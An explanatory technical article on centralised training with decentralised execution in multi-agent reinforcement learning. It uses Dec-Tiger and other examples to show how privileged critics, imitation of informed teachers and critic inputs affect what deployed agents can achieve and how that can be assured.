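# Assuring decentralised agents whose training critic saw information they never observe

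## How a training critic comes to see more than the agents it trains

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is a way to train a team of artificial agents for tasks in which no agent sees the whole situation. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards, and shift towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Training usually happens in a simulator, which holds every fact about the simulated world, including facts that none of the agents can observe. CTDE lets the training procedure use those facts, but once training ends, each agent acts on its own sensor readings.

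The extra information usually enters training through a critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward the team can still expect. Its estimates guide the agents' learning, and the developers discard it after training. The deployed agents' behaviour has therefore been shaped by a network that had better information than they will ever have. The details of this arrangement affect whether the agents do what the training aimed at and how anyone could verify it.

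Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, remarks that CTDE has no formal definition and uses the term broadly, for learning with any information or coordination that is missing during execution. Such information is often called privileged information. One alternative to CTDE is for a central controller to keep running the team after training, but this needs fast and reliable communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Another is for each agent to learn separately from the start, which is the only option where no central training phase exists. CTDE lies between these two and is the most common of the three.

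### Two agents, two doors and a tiger

Dec-Tiger, a small, classic test problem from 2003, helps illustrate the terms. Two agents face two doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind the left or the right one. At each step, each agent either listens or opens a door. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise. The agents' errors are independent, and neither learns what the other heard. The episode ends as soon as either agent opens a door. These rules and the payoffs below follow the version in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024).

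| What the two agents do | Reward to the team |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The problem is hard because the agents can disagree. Suppose each agent listens once and then opens the door opposite the sound. Both choose the safe door with probability 0.7225, both choose the tiger's door with probability 0.0225, and they choose different doors with probability 0.255. Opening the doors then yields an average reward of −12.175, and listening lowers the total to −14.175. Opening a pre-agreed door without listening averages −15, which is only slightly worse.

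A second round of listening lowers the team's total. If the agents toss a coin after contradictory sounds, each still picks the safe door exactly 85% of the time, and the extra round subtracts another 2 from the team's reward. Lyu and colleagues compute a total of −16.175 for this policy. With a third round, an agent that follows the majority of the three sounds is right about 94% of the time, and the team's total rises to just above zero. Each of these totals is an execution return, the reward that the agents earn when they act alone on local information.

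### What each agent has to go on

Dec-Tiger is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard mathematical form of such problems. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and actions. The environment is always in a global state s, which describes it completely. In Dec-Tiger, s is either tiger-left or tiger-right and stays fixed for the whole episode. In a simulated battle, s would include the position and health of every unit.

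Each agent i chooses an action a_i, and together these form the joint action a. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the next state is s′. A reward function R(s, a) gives the whole team one number. Agent i then receives an observation o_i, such as "hear-left", whose probability depends on the joint action and the new state. The team's objective J is the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The Dec-Tiger totals above leave out the discount.

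One observation is seldom enough to act on, so an agent needs memory. Its local history h_i is the sequence of its own past actions and observations. The joint history h contains the local histories of all the agents, and no agent has access to it. A policy π_i(a_i | h_i) gives the probability that agent i chooses action a_i after history h_i. The team's policy is the product of these separate policies, so no agent's choice can depend on what only another agent has observed.

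Reactive policies use only the latest observation, and Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. A reactive agent in Dec-Tiger cannot count the sounds it has heard, so it would not benefit from the third round of listening.

A history also determines a belief b(h) = Pr(s | h), the probability of each global state given that history. An agent that has heard the tiger once on the left should put 85% on tiger-left. A second sound on the left raises this to 97%, while a sound on the right returns it to 50%. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, the joint history supports a belief of 99.9%, but neither agent can reach that figure because each has heard only two of the four sounds.

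*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) points out that an agent acting alone needs only its belief about the hidden state from its history. An agent in a team needs more, because even when it is 97% sure where the tiger is, its partner may have heard something different and be about to open the other door.

Computing the best team policy directly is feasible only for tiny cases. Over three steps of Dec-Tiger, an agent can meet seven histories and must choose among three actions at each, which makes 2,187 deterministic policies for one agent and nearly 4.8 million for the pair. Over five steps, the pair has about 4 × 10^29. In the worst case, the difficulty grows roughly doubly exponentially, whereas a problem in which every agent sees the state can be solved in polynomial time. Developers therefore train neural networks by trial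 and error and accept a policy that is good but not provably the best.

### Actors, critics and the policy gradient

The actor is the network that serves as the policy. It takes in a local history and outputs a probability for each action. Its behaviour depends on its parameters θ, which training adjusts to increase J.

The policy gradient is the rule for the direction of that change. For agent i it reads

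∇J = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ].

The factor ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely after that history. Q(h, a) is the reward the team can expect if it takes joint action a after joint history h and then continues with its current policies. E is the average over what occurs when the team acts. Following this gradient makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward the team can expect after it.

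On its own, this rule is very noisy. If every outcome in a game is positive, every update makes the chosen action more likely, and the agent can learn which actions are better only from differences in the size of the updates. The usual remedy is to subtract V(h), the reward expected after history h before anyone chooses an action. The difference, A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h), is called the advantage, and it is positive for actions that do better than expected and negative for those that do worse. Since V(h) does not depend on the action, subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

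Nobody knows V or Q in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate them from experience. The critic only has to output a number during training and never has to run on a robot, so the designer is free to choose its inputs, including privileged information that the agents never observe. A history critic V(h) receives the histories, a state critic V(s) receives only the global state, and a history-state critic V(h, s) receives both. The information gap is the difference between what the critic receives and what an acting agent can know. A state critic can bias the updates when the agents depend on memory, even though the state is compact and accurate, which makes this critic seem the natural choice.

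Amato stresses that a critic with access to the whole state predicts the reward these particular agents will earn with their limited information, not what an all-seeing controller could earn in their place. In Dec-Tiger, if the agents currently open doors at random, an accurate critic that receives "tiger-left" predicts a heavy loss, rather than the 20 points such a controller could earn.

### One round of MAPPO

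Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is one of the most popular methods of this kind. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) adapted it from PPO, a single-agent algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Training repeats the same round many times.

The round begins with play. At each step, every actor receives its own agent's latest observation and a running summary of earlier ones, kept by a recurrent network (a network with memory). The actor outputs action probabilities, and the program draws an action from them. Meanwhile the critic V(s), which has its own parameters φ, takes the global state and estimates future reward. The simulator carries out the joint action and returns the shared reward, the new state and the new observations. The program stores all of this in a buffer, including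 the critic's estimate, which no actor receives.

After a batch of episodes the program works out how each step compared with expectations. The basic quantity is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

the reward at step t plus the critic's estimate afterwards, minus its estimate before. Suppose the critic predicted 4, the step cost 2, and the critic then predicted 9. Without discounting, δ is 3: the step left the team three points better off than expected. MAPPO combines the δ of the current step with those of later steps, giving distant ones less weight, and the result is its estimate of the advantage A.

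Next come the actors. For each stored action the program computes a ratio r, the probability that the updated actor gives to the action divided by the probability that the old actor gave it. It then adjusts θ to increase

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

averaged over the batch, with a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. The "clip" function holds r within a narrow band around 1. If an actor chose to listen with probability 0.5, listening turned out well, and ε is 0.1, the formula stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.55. A bad action has a matching floor at 0.45. Yu and colleagues advise keeping ε below 0.2, and using each batch for no more than ten passes on difficult tasks. They suspect that larger changes destabilise learning because every agent is part of the environment to which its teammates are adapting.

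In the same round, the program compares each of the critic's estimates with the discounted reward that followed and adjusts the critic's parameters, φ, to reduce the error. It then discards the batch, and the updated actors play again. After training, the developer keeps the actors' parameters, θ, and discards φ.

The actors never receive privileged information in this loop. Even in the simulator, where the tiger's position is stored in memory, each actor's input is its own sequence of sounds. The critic supplies a number for an action already taken, and the training update uses that number to change θ. If the team opens the safe door after a lucky sound, the advantage is positive and the update makes the actors more likely to open after such a sound, but it doesn't tell them where the tiger was. Because the critic influences the actors only through these updates, its accuracy can prove only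 so much about them. Agents of the same type often share one set of parameters, so their combined experience trains a single network, but each copy still runs on its own agent's history.

"Global state" means different things in practice. In the particle worlds, which are simple two-dimensional test games, Yu and colleagues had no global state available, so they joined all the agents' observations into one list. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, they gave the critic the agent's observation plus the agent's own hidden cards. For StarCraft combat, they recommend adding the agent's own observation to the simulator's description of all units, because that description omits details such as which actions the agent can take. Their pseudocode also gives the critic a recurrent memory, although their formula, V(s), depends only on the current state. This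 mismatch helps explain why Amato faults their method, MAPPO, for using a state critic, while Lyu and colleagues list it among methods that use both history and state. Finding out what a given critic received therefore requires checking the code.

### Where the arrangement came from

The idea of planning centrally and acting separately is older than deep learning. Amato traces it to the 2002 paper that introduced the Dec-POMDP, and before that to the team decision theory of the 1950s. Its present form, which uses a neural critic that the developer discards after training, dates from 2017.

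COMA came first, in May of that year. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster et al., 2017) used a central critic to work out which agent deserved credit for a shared reward. The critic compares the action an agent took with the average over the actions it could have taken, while holding its teammates' actions fixed. If two Dec-Tiger agents choose among their three actions at random and happen to open different doors, the team receives −100. With the partner opening the safe door, the other agent's three actions would earn the team about −24 on average, so opening the tiger's door scores −76. The partner scores −16 even though it opened the safe door, because the team would have lost less if both had opened the tiger's door. In tests on StarCraft combat, COMA trained faster and performed better at the end of training than other multi-agent actor-critic methods.

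A month later, *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). It gives each agent its own critic, so it also works where the agents' rewards differ or conflict. Each critic receives the actions of all agents and information about the whole environment, while each actor is reactive, receiving only its own current observation.

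The name "asymmetric actor-critic" comes from work on a single robot. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm entirely in simulation. The critic received the exact positions and velocities of the joints and of a block on the table, while the actor received camera images with depth. On the real robot, the trained actor succeeded in all five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it, and moving it to a target. When the critic also received only images, the actor failed all five attempts at each task. Policies trained without random variation in textures, lighting and camera position also failed every time on the real arm, so the asymmetry was not enough by itself.

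Baisero and Amato observe that each image showed a nearly complete and unobstructed view of the workspace, so the actor lacked very little of the information the critic had. The experiment is good evidence that a compact input makes a critic easier to train, but it provides almost no evidence about cases where the agent has to find out something hidden, as in Dec-Tiger.

MAPPO followed in 2021 and is now far more common than COMA or MADDPG. The 2025 survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* calls CTDE the dominant model of coordination in current research and applications, and lists autonomous vehicles and drone teams among the settings that suit it. It adds that training still needs central infrastructure, which some fully distributed or privacy-sensitive systems cannot provide.

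*Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment* (Fan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated team of drones that serve as flying radio relays and try to keep moving ground stations within range. During training, the critic receives the positions of all drones and stations. In flight, each drone has only its own position and velocity, the stations within its sensing radius, and messages from drones whose radio signal is strong enough. With five drones and ten stations, the team covered 76% of the stations on average, against 68% for MAPPO under the same limits on sensing and radio. Both methods use a critic with global information, so the critic cannot account for the gap. The messages between drones probably explain much of it, since a version of the system without them covered 65%.

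## Stating what is to be assured, and what local information allows

The drone team kept 76% of the ground stations in range. Someone could cite that figure to support four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | For the drone team | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed actors meet a requirement under stated conditions | With five drones and ten stations, average coverage is at least 70% | Tests of the actors alone under those conditions, or a proof |
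| The actors match a team that knows the state | Coverage is as high as if every drone knew every position | The return of the informed team, to set beside the actors' own |
| Training found the best policy that local information permits | No other actors with the same sensors and radios would cover more | An exact solution, or an upper bound on what any local policy can earn |
| The behaviour survives changed conditions | Coverage holds up when a drone fails or the stations move faster | Tests or proofs under the changed conditions, and a record of what training varied |

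A team can meet its requirement even if training missed a better policy, and it can fall short even with the best policy its sensors allow. An operator mostly needs to know whether the team meets its requirement and how it performs when conditions change. Papers on training methods mostly compare methods, which shows that one found better policies than the others but not that it found the best policy possible.

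A requirement has to be something an observer could check against a record of what happened, such as the share of stations in range or the number of collisions. "The drones coordinate well" is too vague to test. The requirement should also state the conditions, including how many drones fly, how the stations move and how noisy the sensors are.

### Why the critic drops out of the calculation

Whether the actors meet a requirement depends on what happens when they run. Let a trajectory τ be the full record of one episode, with every state, joint action and joint observation. Its probability is

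P(τ) = Pr(s_0) ∏_t [ ∏_i π_i(a_{i,t} | h_{i,t}) ] · T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) · O(o_{t+1} | a_t, s_{t+1}).

Pr(s_0) is the probability of the starting state, O is the probability of the joint observation, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. As Lyu and colleagues note, a Dec-POMDP and a set of policies together determine the probability of everything that can happen. If the Dec-Tiger agents listen once and then open the door opposite the sound, the chance that the tiger is on the left, both agents hear it there and both open the right-hand door is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 36%. The factors for the actors' choices are all 1 because this policy is deterministic.

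No factor in the formula contains the critic. The critic influenced the actors' parameters θ during training, but it has no further effect once θ is fixed. Two training runs that ended with the same θ would give actors that behave identically, even if one run had an accurate critic and the other a very inaccurate one.

A requirement is a function f(τ) of the trajectory, such as one that equals 1 if the agents open different doors and 0 otherwise. The probability of a violation is the sum of P(τ)f(τ) over all trajectories. Running the actors draws trajectories from P, so the share of test episodes with a violation estimates this probability directly. For the agents who listen once, that share would converge to 25.5%.

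The critic's output is no substitute for this, because it is a prediction learned from earlier versions of the actors and may be wrong. Even a correct prediction is only an average, which can hide a rare loss of 100 among many modest gains.

The formula also shows what a test must hold fixed. The starting states, T and O belong to the test environment, so the result holds for that environment. The policies must be the ones that will run in deployment. If a program samples actions during training and picks the most probable action afterwards, π_i has changed, and scores obtained with sampling do not carry over exactly.

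Tests show only what the actors do in the situations that come up. In Dec-Tiger, a tester can fully establish how an actor chooses after five sounds by querying it on all 32 possible sequences. An actor that receives camera images has far too many possible histories to test them all, so it could pass every test and still behave quite differently after a history that no test produced.

The training history is evidence about untested behaviour, though weaker evidence than a test. It shows which situations the actors practised in, which reward they were trained on and what information their critic received. Suppose the critic received only the global state, which did not record whether an agent had checked for a hazard. The critic would then have given the same estimate whether or not the agent had checked. That is a specific reason to doubt the actors in rare hazardous cases, even if they have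 passed every test so far.

The training history matters even more for the claim about changed conditions, because a change in T, O or the starting states changes P(τ), and the old tests then estimate the wrong distribution.

### Do training scores overstate what agents can do alone?

Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh (2026) argue in *TANDEM* that actors can come to rely too heavily on a central critic, so that "training performance overstates the autonomous performance deployment requires". TANDEM is their training method, in which one critic estimates future reward both from the whole state and from each agent's partial view.

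The trajectory formula lets us check this statement. The return that a program records during training is an average over trajectories. If the local actors chose all the actions in those trajectories, the recorded return is already an execution return, and removing the critic cannot lower it. The statement is therefore false for methods such as MAPPO, whose training round was described earlier, and TANDEM, whose pseudocode shows that the agents act before the program consults the critic.

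A training score can still differ from a later test score for other reasons. The test may use new simulated worlds, or the developers may have picked the best of many saved versions, which favours versions that scored well by luck. Random exploration usually lowers the training score. In the experiments of Saleh Abadi and colleagues, some of the comparison methods still chose random actions about half the time at the end of training, but never in the tests. The difference between training and test scores therefore combines the effect of removing the critic with the effects of these other changes.

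Training with the critic may well have produced worse actors than some other kind of training would have, and perhaps that is the underlying worry. But this concerns whether training found the best local policy, and the training score can be accurate whether or not it did.

The statement can hold when information from outside an agent's history helps choose the actions during training. *ACPO* (2026) separates the two cases. In CTDE proper, each agent has its own policy during both training and execution. In methods with a "centralized teacher" and "decentralized students", one joint policy acts in the training episodes and separate policies learn to copy it before deployment, so the training score measures the joint policy, which will not be deployed.

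*Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training method that takes actions from a better-informed central policy with probability p_t, and otherwise from the local policies learning to imitate it. The share of experience from the local policies gradually increases during training. Suppose a teacher that observes the tiger's location plays half the training episodes of Dec-Tiger and scores 20 points in each, while local agents that listen three times play the rest and score about 0. The training average is about 10, but the deployed agents will score about 0.

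A safety filter can have the same effect. If a program with access to the whole state overrides dangerous actions during training, the recorded accident rate measures the actors and the filter together. Whether a training score can stand in for a test therefore depends on what information was used to choose the actions, regardless of what the critic saw.

### The ceiling in Dec-Tiger

Dec-Tiger is small enough to show how much reward the agents lose when they lack each kind of information. The totals below use the rewards given earlier, with no discount and no limit on the number of steps.

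| What the agents know | What they do | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Open the safe door at once | 20 |
| Both agents' sounds | Listen until both hear the same side in the same round, then open | 15.20 |
| Their own sounds only | Listen 3 times and follow the majority | 0.05 |
| Their own sounds only | Listen 5 times and follow the majority | 3.73 |
| Their own sounds only | Listen 7 times and follow the majority | 3.12 |

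When agents share what they hear, their reports agree in 74.5% of rounds. Contradictory reports cancel out and return the pair to even odds, so the agents need 1.34 rounds on average, which reduces their reward by 2.68. When their reports agree, they are right 97% of the time. Both then open the same door, earning 20 if they are right and −50 if they are wrong. That averages 17.89, or 15.20 after the penalty for listening.

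Agents that don't share the sounds they hear have to listen for longer, because each must be confident enough that its partner has reached the same conclusion. After five sounds each, the majority of an agent's sounds is right 97.3% of the time. The two agents still open different doors in 5.2% of episodes, which alone loses the team 5.2 points on average. Listening for two more sounds reduces that loss to 2.4 points but takes 4 points off the score, so the total falls.

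Each total is the value of one particular policy, so it is only a lower bound on what a team with that information could earn. The majority rule is not the best choice for separate agents. Suppose instead that each agent listens twice, opens a door if its two sounds match, and otherwise forgets them and starts again. After the first two sounds, both agents open in 55.5% of episodes, only one opens in 38%, and neither opens in 6.5%. A lone opener who is right still earns the team 9 points, so little is lost when the other agent does not open. Averaged over these cases, the opening step is worth 9.32, and the value V of the policy satisfies V = −4 + 9.32 + 0.065V, which gives 5.69.

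Published results support this arithmetic. The same rule earns 5.19 if the episode stops after three steps. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives the same figure as the three-step optimum for the usual version of the problem, in which play continues after a door opens.

15.20 is also the maximum for agents who pool their sounds. Once two reports agree, opening a door has an expected reward of 17.89. Certainty would add only 2.11, while another round of listening subtracts 2 and fails to confirm the first in about 30% of cases. Agents who do not share can never do better than agents who do, so the best separate policy has a value between 5.69 and 15.20.

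Given these bounds, no local actors could average 16 points if an operator required it, however good their training. Local actors also cannot match the 20 points of a team that knows the state, so falling short of 20 is no sign that training went wrong.

The gap is much wider in the usual version. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) explains that the tiger moves to a random side whenever a door opens, and an agent that was listening cannot notice. A team that knows the state collects 20 points at every step, or 120 in six steps. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024) reports 10.38 for separate agents over six steps.

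### Why the best local policy is usually out of reach

For three steps of Dec-Tiger, a solver can find the best separate policies, and anyone can then check whether training found them too. This is infeasible for most problems. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least a target K in a given number of steps, where there are fewer steps than states. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete with two or more agents. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

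So there is provably no polynomial-time algorithm, even without assuming an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP. This is also why exact methods most likely need the doubly exponential time mentioned earlier. For a single agent with partial observations, the same question is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential rather than doubly exponential time.

The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues start with the puzzle of covering an enormous square grid with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles fit together, and turn it into a task for two agents. The environment picks two positions on the grid at random and reveals one to each agent, which then names a tile for that position. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example if the agents name different tiles for the same position.

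A single controller that saw both positions could name two tiles that fit. Separate agents don't know each other's positions, so they can avoid every penalty only if they have agreed on a complete valid tiling in advance. Finding a perfect pair of policies is therefore as hard as tiling the whole grid, whose size grows exponentially with the length of a position's description.

Some kinds of structure make the problem easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), it becomes NP-complete if each agent influences and observes only its own part of the environment and the agents' observations together reveal the full state. The problem is still hard in that case, but far less hard than it is without this structure.

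The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular problem may be much easier. Still, a training score that has stopped improving is not evidence that the agents have found the best local policies. That evidence has to come from an upper bound on the return. The return of a team that knows the state is an upper bound that is easy to compute, but it can be very loose, as with 120 against 10.38. The return of a team that pools its observations is a tighter bound but harder to compute.

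### The price of decentralisation in maintenance

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses the tighter bound. It simulates a system of four components that wear out, each managed by its own agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Inspections are sometimes wrong, repairs cost money, and a failure of the whole system costs far more.

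The researchers varied how many of the four components the system needs to work. A series system needs all four, while a parallel system needs any one. As a reference, they used a planning program, SARSOP, to control all four components using all the inspection results. They defined the price of decentralisation as the percentage by which a learned policy's cost exceeds the reference's.

The study trained nine algorithms ten times each, saved eleven versions during each run, and measured every version over 100,000 simulated episodes. For the seven algorithms whose agents choose their actions separately, the average performance loss was 0.3% (± 0.4%) in the series system, about 2% when the system needed three working components, about 6% when it needed two, and 10.3% (± 3.9%) in the parallel system.

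Redundancy makes the agents depend on one another. In a series system, each agent should keep its component working whatever the others do. In the parallel system, the reference policy maintains components 1 and 2 and lets the other two decay, so whether a repair is worth its cost depends on what the other agents do.

In the series system, these results nearly establish that training found the best local policies, since separate agents cannot do better than the best central controller. The 10.3% in the parallel system is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of missing information and incomplete learning. The best policy with separate information cost 6.3% more than the reference, so on this measure missing information explains at most 6.3 points, and the rest of the average is a failure of learning. One of the seven algorithms gave every agent all the information and separated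 only the choice of actions, but it still cost 6.8% more than the reference.

The true gap could be larger than these figures suggest, because they come from the best of ten training runs for each algorithm and a typical run did worse. The reference has also not been proven optimal, since in the parallel system the planner's estimate of the lowest possible cost was 13% below what its policy achieved. Even so, comparing the learned policies with this reference is much more informative than the usual comparison with a rule of thumb. In the parallel system, the best rule for inspections and repairs cost 39% more than the reference, so all the learned policies would have looked excellent beside it.

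Bhustali and colleagues also tested a case in which nothing is hidden from the agents. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first and 7 if both choose the second, but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The best policy needs no information, yet the simplest algorithm with a central critic usually converged on the choice that earns 7, and MAPPO also missed the optimum. Choosing the first action is risky while the partner is experimenting, so the agents learn to avoid it. Training can therefore fail to find the best local policy even when the critic has no information that the agents lack.

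The best separate policy in the parallel system is relevant to the claim about changed conditions. Under this policy, agents 1 and 2 each made a repair every five steps, one starting at step 7 and the other at step 4, so their repairs alternated. The agents had no clock, did not inspect their components and could not observe each other's repairs. Each tracked how far its own component had probably decayed since the start, and every episode started from the same estimate of the components' condition.

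Tests from that starting point would show reliable coordination. But if one component entered service later than the other, the two cycles could synchronise, leaving longer periods in which both components were worn, and neither agent could detect this. Bhustali and colleagues leave the robustness of learned coordination to future work, and warn that policies may exploit accidental regularities of the training environment.

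### Why copying a better-informed teacher can fail

A policy for a team that knows the state is comparatively easy to find, but training local agents to copy it works badly in Dec-Tiger. The informed teacher immediately opens the safe door, which is the left one in half the episodes and the right one in the other half. An agent that has heard nothing can best match this behaviour by opening a door at random. Two agents doing so independently choose different doors half the time and earn −57.5 on average, far worse than the −15 they would average by both opening a pre-agreed door.

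*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses the term "imitation gap" for this mismatch between what the teacher and the student can observe. The teacher does not need to explore, so its demonstrations never include the exploration that the student needs. In Dec-Tiger, the student never sees anyone listen. According to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the student instead learns the teacher's policy averaged over the private information.

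*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) measured the gap with single agents in simulation. In one task, the agent starts in the middle of a grid and must reach one of the four corners. The teacher knows which corner, while the student must try them in turn. In another, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and never needs to turn, while the student sees only the three cells in front of it and must look around for obstacles. In a third, the student moves through a three-dimensional room collecting objects.

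| Share of episodes in which the agent succeeded | Hidden corner | Restricted view | Three-dimensional room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Student that copies the teacher | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| Student that learns from its own rewards | 100% | 100% | 78% |

In the first task, the copying student did about as well as an agent that picks a corner at random and never tries another. Training the student on what the teacher would have done in the situations the student reached raised success to 84% in the room, but only to 38% and 15% in the other two tasks. When students had the same information as the teacher, every copying method matched the teacher or came close, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

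Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that a student copying a better-informed teacher can fall short even with unlimited data. They construct a task with one step, two states, two observations and two actions, where a number γ between 0 and 1 measures how well the observations distinguish the states. The student falls short of the best policy for its own observations by at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4, where ε can be arbitrarily small. This holds however much data the student receives and whichever standard measure of similarity it uses to copy the teacher. When γ is 0.2, the loss is at least about 0.2, with rewards between 0 and 1.

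Cai and colleagues also identify a condition under which copying the teacher works, which they call the deterministic filter condition. It holds when the first observation reveals the state and, from then on, the previous state, the last action and the new observation always determine the current state. A student can then work out the state from its history and do what the teacher would do. Dec-Tiger violates the condition because an agent can't be certain of the state, however many sounds it hears.

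Mammadov and colleagues instead let the teacher act only on features that the student's observations can also supply, so the teacher itself has to learn to explore. Students trained this way succeeded in 100%, 100% and 98% of episodes, although the researchers do not guarantee that the method always removes the gap.

Teams face a further difficulty even when nothing is hidden, because a central teacher can make one agent's choice depend on another's, and separate students cannot reproduce that. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which the agents must choose numbers that fit together, such as 4, 3 and 3. If the teacher picks 3 or 4 for the first agent at random and adjusts the rest to match, students who copy it separately succeed only half the time. The problem would not arise if the teacher always chose 4, 3 and 3.

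With a critic like MAPPO's, the actors don't imitate another policy, so training can credit an agent for listening before it opens a door. Whether the agent gets the right amount of credit depends on the critic's inputs.

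## Choosing the critic's inputs so that training pursues the right goal

Each training update makes an action more or less likely by an amount that the critic helps to compute. If these amounts are right on average, training raises the execution return. Otherwise, the updates have a gradient bias, and training optimises for a different goal however long it runs. Whether there is a bias depends largely on the critic's inputs, and designers usually choose among four sets of inputs.

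| Critic | Value it estimates | Its inputs in Dec-Tiger, besides the current actions |
|---|---|---|
| Local-history critic | Q_i(h_i, a_i) | One agent's past sounds and actions |
| Joint-history critic | Q(h, a) | Both agents' past sounds and actions |
| State critic | Q(s, a) | The tiger's side |
| History-state critic | Q(h, s, a) | Both agents' past sounds and actions, and the tiger's side |

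All four critics estimate the team's future reward under its current policies. They differ in which information they don't receive and so have to average over. The local-history critic uses no privileged information, so an agent could train one without central help.

The theorems about these critics assume that each critic has learned its value exactly. Lyu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, because the actors keep changing and a real critic always lags behind them. The theorems therefore describe the errors that would remain if the critic learned perfectly.

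A single condition decides whether a critic's inputs are suitable. Let W be the number that multiplies ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) in agent i's update. The average update is

E[ W ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ] = E[ E[W | h_i, a_i] ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ],

because the gradient factor depends only on the agent's own history and action. W may vary with the tiger's position or with the sounds that the partner heard, but this variation averages out, and only the inner average E[W | h_i, a_i] affects the direction of training. The direction is right if the inner average equals Q_i(h_i, a_i), the reward that the team can expect once agent i has taken a_i after h_i.

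### Critics that receive the histories

A joint-history critic meets the condition. Q(h, a) is the expected future reward given everyone's histories and actions. Averaging it over the histories and actions that agent i doesn't know leaves the expected future reward given only h_i and a_i, so

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ].

The joint-history critic and the local-history critic therefore give every actor the same average update. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) first proved this for agents that remember a fixed number of steps, in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Lyu and colleagues (2024) remove that limit by weighting each history by how often it occurs, with later steps counting for less.

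Adding the state does no harm as long as the histories stay. Baisero and Amato proved for a single agent that

Q(h, a) = E[ Q(h, s, a) | h ],

and Lyu and colleagues extended the result to teams. The proof again averages over something the agents don't know, this time the state. It relies on the fact that the agents choose their actions from their histories alone, so once the history is fixed, an action carries no further information about the state.

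Baisero and Amato explain that it is useful to give the critic both the history and the state, because the history determines how the agents will behave from now on and the state determines how the environment will behave. With both, the critic can estimate the future reward of these agents in this situation.

### Correct updates can still lead to a poor result

Because the average updates are equal, a central history critic does not help agents coordinate, although designers often expect it to. The Climb Game shows why. The table below gives all the rewards for this one-step game.

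| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action | Agent 2: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: second action | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: third action | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random. A local critic for agent 1 learns that the agent's three actions earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 on average, so training favours the third. A central critic learns the whole table, including the 11. But when agent 1 tries its first action, agent 2 is equally likely to choose any of its three, so the central critic's estimates are 11, −30 and 0 equally often. These also average −6.33, and training still favours agent 1's third action.

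Agent 1's first action is its best choice only when agent 2 chooses its first action at least about 65% of the time, assuming agent 2 splits its other choices equally. Neither agent has a reason to start choosing its first action that often on its own. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, agents with either kind of critic settled on the third action and earned 5, while a central controller always reached the reward of 11.

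Even the reward of 5 is not a stable optimum, because agent 2 could raise it to 6 by switching to its second action, and agent 1 could then raise it to 7 by doing the same. The agents in Bhustali and colleagues' study usually reached 7, but those in the other study had probably almost stopped trying alternatives by the time the switch became worthwhile.

With an unbiased gradient, each small step raises the execution return on average, but the steps may not end at the best policy the agents could carry out.

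### What a state critic leaves out

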